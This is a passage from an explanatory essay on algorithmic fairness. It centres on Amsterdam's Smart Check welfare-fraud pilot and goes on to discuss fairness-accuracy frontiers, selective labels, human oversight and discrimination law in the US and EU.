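None of these three studies measured what happened when clinicians used a model with a better target. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the care-management algorithm, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a test on stored data, and in 2019 the researchers and the company were still working on a version for hospitals to use.

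Studies of medical algorithms have more often examined how to reduce bias than measured its effects. The evidence review *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* included 58 studies, of which 44 examined ways to reduce bias or disparities and 17 examined how algorithms affected disparities.

The network identified patients with severe knee pain but low X-ray grades, many of them Black, who might qualify for surgery under a different rule. Before practice changes, doctors need to know whether surgery would help these patients. The network's developers had no data on how such patients fare after a knee replacement, and they knew of no trial showing that the benefit depends on how the X-ray looks. If the operation relieves their pain as well as it does other patients', the current grading keeps them from getting an effective treatment. If it doesn't, using the network's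 score would lead more Black patients to have major surgery for little benefit.

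## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a learned policy called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city corrected the nationality bias, and the new version looked fair in tests. The city then tried it in a live pilot, which none of the three health studies had done with their models. Across nearly 1,600 applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city went back to its caseworkers, although it had found that they also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

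Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. Their story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

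### What the city wanted to improve

A caseworker checks each welfare application in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

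Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding whom to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much welfare have to pay back the excess.

Officials knew that such a project could do serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm played a part, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

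### An explainable model with 15 inputs

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its simplest form, with $p$ as the estimated chance that an application is worth investigating,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15}).$$

An official can see how much each input, such as an applicant's assets, raised or lowered the score. This is much harder with the boosted trees in the New York bail study, which combine inputs in complicated ways. But an official can know which input raised a score without knowing whether it should have.

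The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

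Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

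### Bias in the first model

The city ran the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this measure and three alternatives for the first model.

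| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The conflict is the same as with COMPAS in Florida. The model's flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but it also flagged a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

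The city measured the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which also made the gap look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were 70 percent more likely. The figures imply that 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53 percent of Dutch applicants, so the non-Dutch group had proportionally fewer people who could be wrongly flagged.

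The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were less biased overall than the model and erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and more women.

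Selective labels could explain why a model trained on caseworkers' investigations had the opposite bias to the caseworkers. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds than other applicants, more of the investigations into Dutch applicants would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would then associate traits common among Dutch applicants with low risk. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it.

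### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. A case from group $g$ with outcome $c$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(g)\,P(c)}{P(g,c)},$$

which is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Here is an invented example with 1,000 past investigations.

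| | Cases | Weight | Cases after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

Before weighting, 40 percent of the Western cases and 65 percent of the non-Western cases are worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 50 percent in both groups, so the model gains less from using traits that are proxies for nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

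Reweighting helps to undo caseworkers' bias if their choices created the difference between the groups. If the difference was real, the model will now underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets with a real difference and accurate records. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, reweighting raised its false negative rate by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from missing more cases in that group, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A missed case in medicine leaves a patient untreated, whereas in welfare checks the missed person avoids an investigation and members of the other group are harmed because they are flagged more often.

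After the correction, the model was now equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's internal tests, and it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The share of flags that were wrong now differed more between groups. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results by nationality could still hide discrimination against, say, migrant women.

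### The live pilot

The pilot lasted about three months in 2023, from April to July according to the city's register entry and from June to August according to Lighthouse. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Parents were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, although the city had not checked for this. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and its flags were about as likely to be justified as the caseworkers' had been.

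The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds because accounts of the pilot conflict. In the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the model was compared with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants.

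### Why the correction did not last

The model flagged too many applicants for investigation because it had learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so a cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

A lower share of applicants needing investigation would not by itself have reversed the bias. Suppose the corrected model wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group in testing, when 40 percent of non-Dutch and 53 percent of Dutch applicants needed no investigation. Among the applicants who needed no investigation, it would then have flagged 35 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. If those rates had stayed the same in the pilot and 90 percent of both groups had needed no investigation, the model would have wrongly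 flagged about 32 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 24 percent of all Dutch applicants, so the bias would still have been against non-Dutch applicants, as it was originally.

Reweighting can't be the whole explanation either. The reweighted model was still biased against men in testing but was biased against women in the pilot, even though the weights had not changed. Something else must have changed, and there are three main candidates.

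One possible explanation for the gap is chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of applicants overall. With a 22 percent gap, it would have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent, the counts would be about 176 women and 144 men, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

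The applicants also differed from those in the training data, because the model had learned from people whom caseworkers already found suspicious but in the pilot scored everyone who applied. Several past addresses might indicate a problem when an applicant is already under suspicion, but might otherwise only mean that someone had recently left a partner. If such people were more often women or Dutch, the model would wrongly flag more applicants from those groups, and a fairness test on past investigations would not have revealed it.

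Finally, staff may have labelled live cases differently from the earlier ones, which had no consequences for anyone. A "false positive" here is a case in which staff found nothing worth investigating, so if they cleared women more readily than men, the model would look biased against women even if its scores were fair. This might also help explain why caseworkers and the model in the pilot seemed to share the same bias.

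To separate these explanations, the city would have needed investigators to review a random sample of all applications without knowing which ones the model had flagged. That would have meant scrutinising many people who had done nothing wrong, though reviewing only the paperwork would have been less intrusive.

### The client council's objections

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project from the start. The city presented its plan in autumn 2021. After the council's feedback, it reduced the number of inputs and removed age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

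At that rate, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applicants would have been committing fraud. Even if the model had flagged only 7 percent of applicants, or 112 people, at least 64 of them would not have been committing fraud. But Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt, so the fraud rate alone understates what a good model could have achieved.

The city went ahead, with approval from its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The city's later page on involving citizens in AI projects, openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the council's contribution as "valuable input" and does not mention that the council wanted the project stopped.

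Some opponents objected to the model's purpose as much as to its errors. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, suggested the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

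### Stopping the pilot and returning to caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. He later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

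Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the decision troubling because it restored a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city had promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

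The city had good reason to stop using the model on real applicants, since it led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably, but this didn't justify ending the study of it. The city could have let the model score applications in the background, with a higher cut-off, while only the caseworkers' decisions took effect. The model's mistakes would then have harmed nobody, and the city could have compared the model with the caseworkers on the same applicants, at least in cases that somebody then investigated.

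Dutch opinion on risk profiling remains divided. Amnesty International wants the government to stop using risk-profiling algorithms immediately and wants them banned (van Trigt, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, thinks profiling could be acceptable in some cases if done properly, but doubts that it is always worth the expense. She also points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that these methods can measure a gap between groups but can't determine whether it is justified.

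Human decisions need the same scrutiny, as an investigation into another Dutch agency shows. In October 2026 journalists revealed an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the fraud unit of the UWV, the national benefits agency. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44 percent of the files but received 74 percent of the fines. They received about 3.6 times as many fines per file as other people. These totals don't show whether the offences were equally serious, so they can't establish how much of the gap was due to bias. The analysts recommended further research, but the agency never carried it out.

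## What standard an algorithm must meet to count as an improvement

Amsterdam rejected its welfare model for being biased and no more accurate than its caseworkers, then went back to relying on those caseworkers, who had similar biases. If an algorithm only has to beat the people it would replace, the model did roughly as well as they did. But some critics would have rejected it even if it had done better, because a fairer model was possible, because applicants could not effectively challenge its scores, or because the city should not have been ranking them by predicted risk at all. Each objection implies a different standard, and US and European law draws on several of them.

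### Better results than current decisions

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein compare algorithms with the human decisions they would change, rather than with an ideal decision-maker. The New York bail study, which three of them also worked on, compared an algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. To count as an improvement, an algorithm must also leave no group worse off.

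The condition that no group be made worse off is hard to meet when the number of people in jail is fixed, as in the New York simulation, because jailing fewer people from one group means jailing more from another. If "worse off" means "jailed more often", only a rule that jails each group exactly as often as the judges did can pass. Such a rule can still do better than the judges by jailing riskier people within each group, but it would have to rank the people in each group separately, which raises legal problems.

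A court can avoid the conflict by using better predictions to jail fewer people, since every group can then gain. An employer with a fixed number of interviews cannot do this. At the Fortune 500 firm, the exploration rule reduced interviews for Asian applicants when it used race and for white applicants when it did not, so neither version meets a standard that requires each group to keep its share of interviews.

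The comparison also has to involve the system as it will operate in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may outperform judges on its own yet fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. For example, a county can't use the New York simulation to justify giving its judges a score they are free to ignore.

### Detecting discrimination in people and algorithms

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein also argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. When a woman claims that an employer rejected her because of her sex, a court has to rely on the explanation of a manager who may be lying or may not know the reason. An algorithm's developer chooses an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a training procedure, and an investigator can examine each choice. To see how the choice of outcome affected disparities, Obermeyer and colleagues trained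 the same kind of health model on three different outcomes and compared whom each one selected, a test that can't be run on a hospital's doctors.

This advantage depends on access to the algorithm and its data. Kleinberg and his co-authors say that the law would have to require developers to keep their data and let others examine it. COMPAS's formula is a trade secret, and reporters in Amsterdam could test the welfare model only by sending their code to city officials.

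Investigators also need the right test. Checking whether race affects the score directly will find nothing in a model that does not use race. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a test that works for both people and algorithms. They estimate each person's risk from everything on record, then compare how often people from different groups with the same estimated risk face the same action. If $R$ is the estimated risk, they fit

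$$\Pr(\text{action}) = \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_R R,$$

and the difference between two groups' values of $\beta_{\text{group}}$ is the disparity that risk does not explain.

Jung and colleagues applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers may pat down, or "frisk", someone they suspect of carrying a weapon, but only 1.7 percent of frisks found one. They fitted the risk model to stops from the first two years and measured disparities in the last two.

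| Facts held equal | How much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones |
|---|---|
| None | 13 to 14 points |
| Everything officers recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The middle row shows the usual test for discrimination, which holds the recorded facts equal and misses most of the gap. Those facts include "furtive movements", which were related to race but poorly predicted a weapon, so the test treats a bad reason for a frisk as a good one. The last row is higher than the first because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

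Researchers can also detect unjustified disparities in human decisions if enough information was recorded. The results are less certain than in tests of an algorithm, where the investigator knows exactly what information it used, because officers saw things they did not write down. Jung and colleagues found that large gaps would remain even if their risk estimates were off by an average of half the 1.7 percent base rate. Both kinds of test lack outcomes for people who were not frisked or defendants who were not released.

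### The fairness–accuracy frontier

Beating current decisions is a weak standard when those decisions are poor. A stricter standard compares a rule with every other rule that could use the same information. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) start with a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90 percent of "Blue" patients but only 50 percent of "Red" ones. They call one rule better than another if it makes fewer errors for both groups and narrows the gap between their error rates. The fairness–accuracy frontier is the set of attainable rules that no other attainable rule beats in this way.

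Suppose the hospital could replace its algorithm with any of three invented alternatives.

| Rule | Red patients misdiagnosed | Blue patients misdiagnosed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| A | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| B | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| C | 35% | 35% | None |

Rule A is better than the current rule on every measure, so the hospital has no good reason to keep the current one. But A, B and C each beat the other two in some respect, so if no other rule is attainable, all three are on the frontier. The choice among them depends on the hospital's values. If 80 percent of patients are Blue, A makes the fewest errors overall (14.4 percent, compared with 18 percent for B). B is best for whichever group fares worse, and C treats the groups most equally.

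C is a strange choice because it is worse than B for both groups. Liang and colleagues show that rules like C can be on the frontier only if the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that one group has more errors than the other even under the rule that minimizes its own errors. Here, Red patients still do worse than Blue patients under B, which can happen when the hospital has better records for Blue patients. Liang and colleagues include rules like C because some people value equality enough to accept the loss, but they do not recommend them. Collecting better data on Red patients would be more sensible. When the inputs are not group-skewed, a regulator can reject any proposal that makes both groups worse off without deciding how much to value equality.

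They also show that if an algorithm may use group membership, and a regulator can blur or simplify its other inputs instead of removing them, completely banning any of those inputs that affects decisions makes every attainable goal harder to reach. For example, if a university may consider an applicant's group, banning admissions test scores is a mistake on any view of fairness their model covers, but a ban can be justified if the university may not consider group.

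All of this assumes that errors are measured against the right outcome. A hospital could be on the frontier for predicting medical costs and still give places to the wrong patients.

By the frontier standard, the exploration rule improved on the Fortune 500 firm's recruiters, because it beat them on both hiring rate and minority representation. The standard doesn't rank that rule against supervised learning, because each did better on one of the two goals. A firm could therefore meet the standard with a rule that more than halved the number of Black and Hispanic applicants it interviewed.

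### What incomplete records can prove

Showing that a rule is not on the frontier requires finding a better one, which is difficult with selective labels because many outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, worked out when the recorded outcomes are enough. Their method assumes that every missing outcome would have favoured the current rule. If an alternative still performs better, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

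A hypothetical bank has an algorithm that recommends refusing every applicant of a certain kind. Loan officers approved most of these applicants anyway, so the bank knows how those loans turned out. The two groups are the same size.

| Applicants of this kind | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan and repaid | 60 | 55 |
| Received a loan and defaulted | 20 | 15 |
| Received no loan, so outcome unknown | 20 | 30 |
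| Most cases in which refusing could be right | 40 | 45 |
| Fewest cases in which lending would be right | 60 | 55 |

Even if everyone with an unknown outcome would have defaulted, lending to all these applicants would prevent at least 20 errors in group 1 and 10 in group 2. Approvals rise equally in both groups, so the gap in approval rates stays the same. The bank can therefore be sure that the alternative is better. Liu and colleagues prove that checking this one worst case is enough to tell whether any alternative is sure to be better. If none is better in that case, the current rule could still be on the frontier. Otherwise, their method finds the rule with the largest guaranteed gain for both groups, and the bank can apply that rule without knowing anyone's group.

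The proof requires a lot of data. For a single change like this one, the current rule's recorded mistakes must outnumber everyone else affected by the change. Among the riskiest 1 percent of defendants in New York, recorded failures to appear cover only 27 percent of the group, because judges jailed more than half of it. If both kinds of error count equally, as Liu and colleagues assume, that isn't enough to prove that jailing the whole group is better than releasing it. Recruiters who reject 95 percent of applicants leave even less evidence. If critics can't prove that a better rule exists than the one a company uses, the reason may be that the company recorded too few outcomes.

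To estimate the whole frontier, researchers must assume, as in the New York imputation, that people with missing outcomes resemble others with the same recorded facts.

### Reasons, appeals and the right to a human decision

Someone refused bail or a loan may object to how the decision was made, even if the results are good on average, and one common demand is for individual consideration. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who studies data protection, writes about "individual justice", the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits rather than by generalising from other cases. A risk score can only generalise. Judges also generalise from experience, often from very few facts, but a person can respond to something that nobody thought to record, such as a defendant's childcare problem. An official can do this without making the whole decision. For example, an agency could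 let people add facts to their file and have someone check whether the score still makes sense.

People also want reasons for decisions, which humans seem better able to give, but their explanations may be rationalisations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. The federal judges in the simulated war crimes appeal were likewise influenced by a sympathetic defendant but didn't mention this in their written reasons.

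An explainable model like Amsterdam's shows what caused a high score, but that cause may be a poor reason to investigate. A judge's stated reason, even if it isn't what led to the decision, commits the court to a justification that a higher court can examine and reject.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that to appeal a decision effectively, people need an explanation and a way to see the data about them and have someone correct it. It notes that errors in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, which defendants could not challenge. It also argues that a proper appeals process would cost enough to undermine the savings developers promise. Whether it would depends on how many people appeal and how long each case takes. The cost would matter least for a lender that automates millions of simple decisions, and most for a court, where nearly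 every detained defendant has a reason to object.

The strongest procedural demand is a right to have a human decide. The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that such a right is justified and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The bail evidence gives his view some support, since a defendant in the mid-Atlantic city who insisted on a human decision would probably have got a less accurate one. The child protection evidence supports a right to a human decision, because staff had useful information that the tool lacked. But people do not always want a human. When job applicants in the Philippines had the choice, most preferred an AI interviewer, though a human still made the decision.

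### Human oversight as a safeguard

Governments often respond to these concerns by letting the algorithm advise and requiring an official to decide. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as the default in American public-sector policy, from the White House's national framework to new state bills.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they depend on people recognising bad recommendations, which research suggests people can't do reliably. Green also argues that an official's presence makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when it fails. Green would make the agency responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and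 that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

The evidence on overrides is more mixed than Green's first criticism implies. Staff in Allegheny County recognised some faulty scores, and a minority of bail judges improved on the score. But these results support Green's remedy, because an agency can't know how well its officials oversee an algorithm until it measures their performance. Amsterdam met only part of Green's standard, because it consulted welfare recipients but went ahead despite their objections.

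### Whether to predict at all

The standards so far compare ways of making the same decision, but Wang and colleagues object to the decision itself. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and act on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but software that applies fixed eligibility rules does not, so most of the banks that automated their pandemic loans would be excluded.

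In their invented example, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth help predict accidents, so the policy puts poorer teenagers at a disadvantage. Families move house to improve their scores, and nobody can plan for when a child will be allowed to drive. An age limit of 16 is crude, but everyone knows the rule in advance and nobody can pay to get round it.

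Wang and colleagues list seven flaws. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may differ from what people care about, and the training data may not match the people scored. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and technical fixes do not remove the causes of group differences. Appeals are inadequate, and people change their behaviour to get better scores. They found at least partial evidence of all seven in each of eight prominent systems. They report in their summary, for example, that some places using the Public Safety Assessment have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in the data used to build it. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default and that its developer should have to show otherwise.

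Some of the seven flaws also affect human judgement. A judge who decides whom to detain without a risk score is still predicting the future, with no stated target and no measured error rate. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their importance and did the scoring themselves, so the results can't show how often smaller or better-designed systems fail. Still, it is reasonable to ask for evidence from whoever introduces a system, because one bad rule can affect everyone it is applied to. If existing practice has a known bias, as in Amsterdam, the people who want to keep that practice should have to justify it as well.

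Wang and colleagues' point about decisions has the most support in the cases. Kleinberg and others have compared some policy problems to deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. Detention comes fairly close, since a defendant in jail can't miss court, but cash bail in Wisconsin does not, because it seems to have had little effect on what defendants did.

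Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives. Since nobody can rank candidates precisely, an employer or university could set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it. The lottery would also reveal outcomes for people whom the usual process rejects, which would reduce the problem of selective labels. Wang and colleagues accept that lotteries are unsuitable for bail, where they instead propose helping defendants come to court.

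Courts can reduce missed court dates cheaply. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that a clearer summons form in New York City reduced them by 13 percent and text message reminders by 21 percent. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 5,709 clients of a public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Reminders cut the share who received an arrest warrant for missing court from 12.1 to 9.7 percent, and the share jailed for it from 6.6 to 5.2 percent.

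The New York algorithm achieved a reduction of up to 24.7 percent, but only in a simulation and only by choosing whom to jail. The comparison is loose because the people in the summons study faced minor charges, while many defendants at bail hearings face serious ones. A reminder also won't stop someone who intends to flee. Still, a court should send reminders before fitting a risk model. Otherwise the model will learn from people who forgot their court dates and overestimate the risk of similar people who now get a text.

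### What the law requires

The leading American case on risk scores applied a procedural standard. Eric Loomis, sentenced to six years in prison by a Wisconsin court, argued that the judge should not have considered his COMPAS score because its formula was secret and it relied on data about other people. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the information about himself and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include a warning to judges about its limits, including doubts about how it classifies minority offenders. The court did not ask for evidence that judges sentence better with the score than without it.

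European law comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision in the case of contracts and consent. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve every score. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In Amsterdam, an employee checked every flag, so whether the article applied would depend on how often that employee disagreed with the model.

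The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and courts. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Green criticises this kind of policy. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in one hiring experiment followed biased recommendations even when some thought the advice was poor.

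These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

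The same regulation makes bias easier to detect. A city can't find out whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often if it isn't allowed to record people's ethnicity. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when strictly necessary. The European Union has now extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, with the same safeguards.

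American discrimination law has a standard that resembles the frontier. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not require a high school diploma for promotion, whatever its intent, because the rule excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, an employment practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, it is unlawful if another practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

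Liu and colleagues link this last test to the frontier, since a rule can't be on the frontier if a less discriminatory alternative is just as accurate. In an article that the Digital Government Hub summarises, several legal scholars and computer scientists argue that the law should require developers to search for such alternatives. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data but differ in how they treat groups, so a developer who stops at the first good one may create a disparity that was easy to avoid. For the pymetrics games, a search would also need data on how well the people hired did their jobs, to show whether an alternative serves the employer equally well.

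A separate doctrine, disparate treatment, restricts decisions that use race itself. It limits the use of rules that rank each group separately, including the constrained models in the New York study, even where these would reduce disparities most. Liu and colleagues' improved rules partly avoid this problem because they do not use group membership to decide individual cases, although the developer still needs data on race to find them.

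The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department rejected the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and workers can still bring their own suits against employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants over 40 could pursue a disparate-impact claim together.
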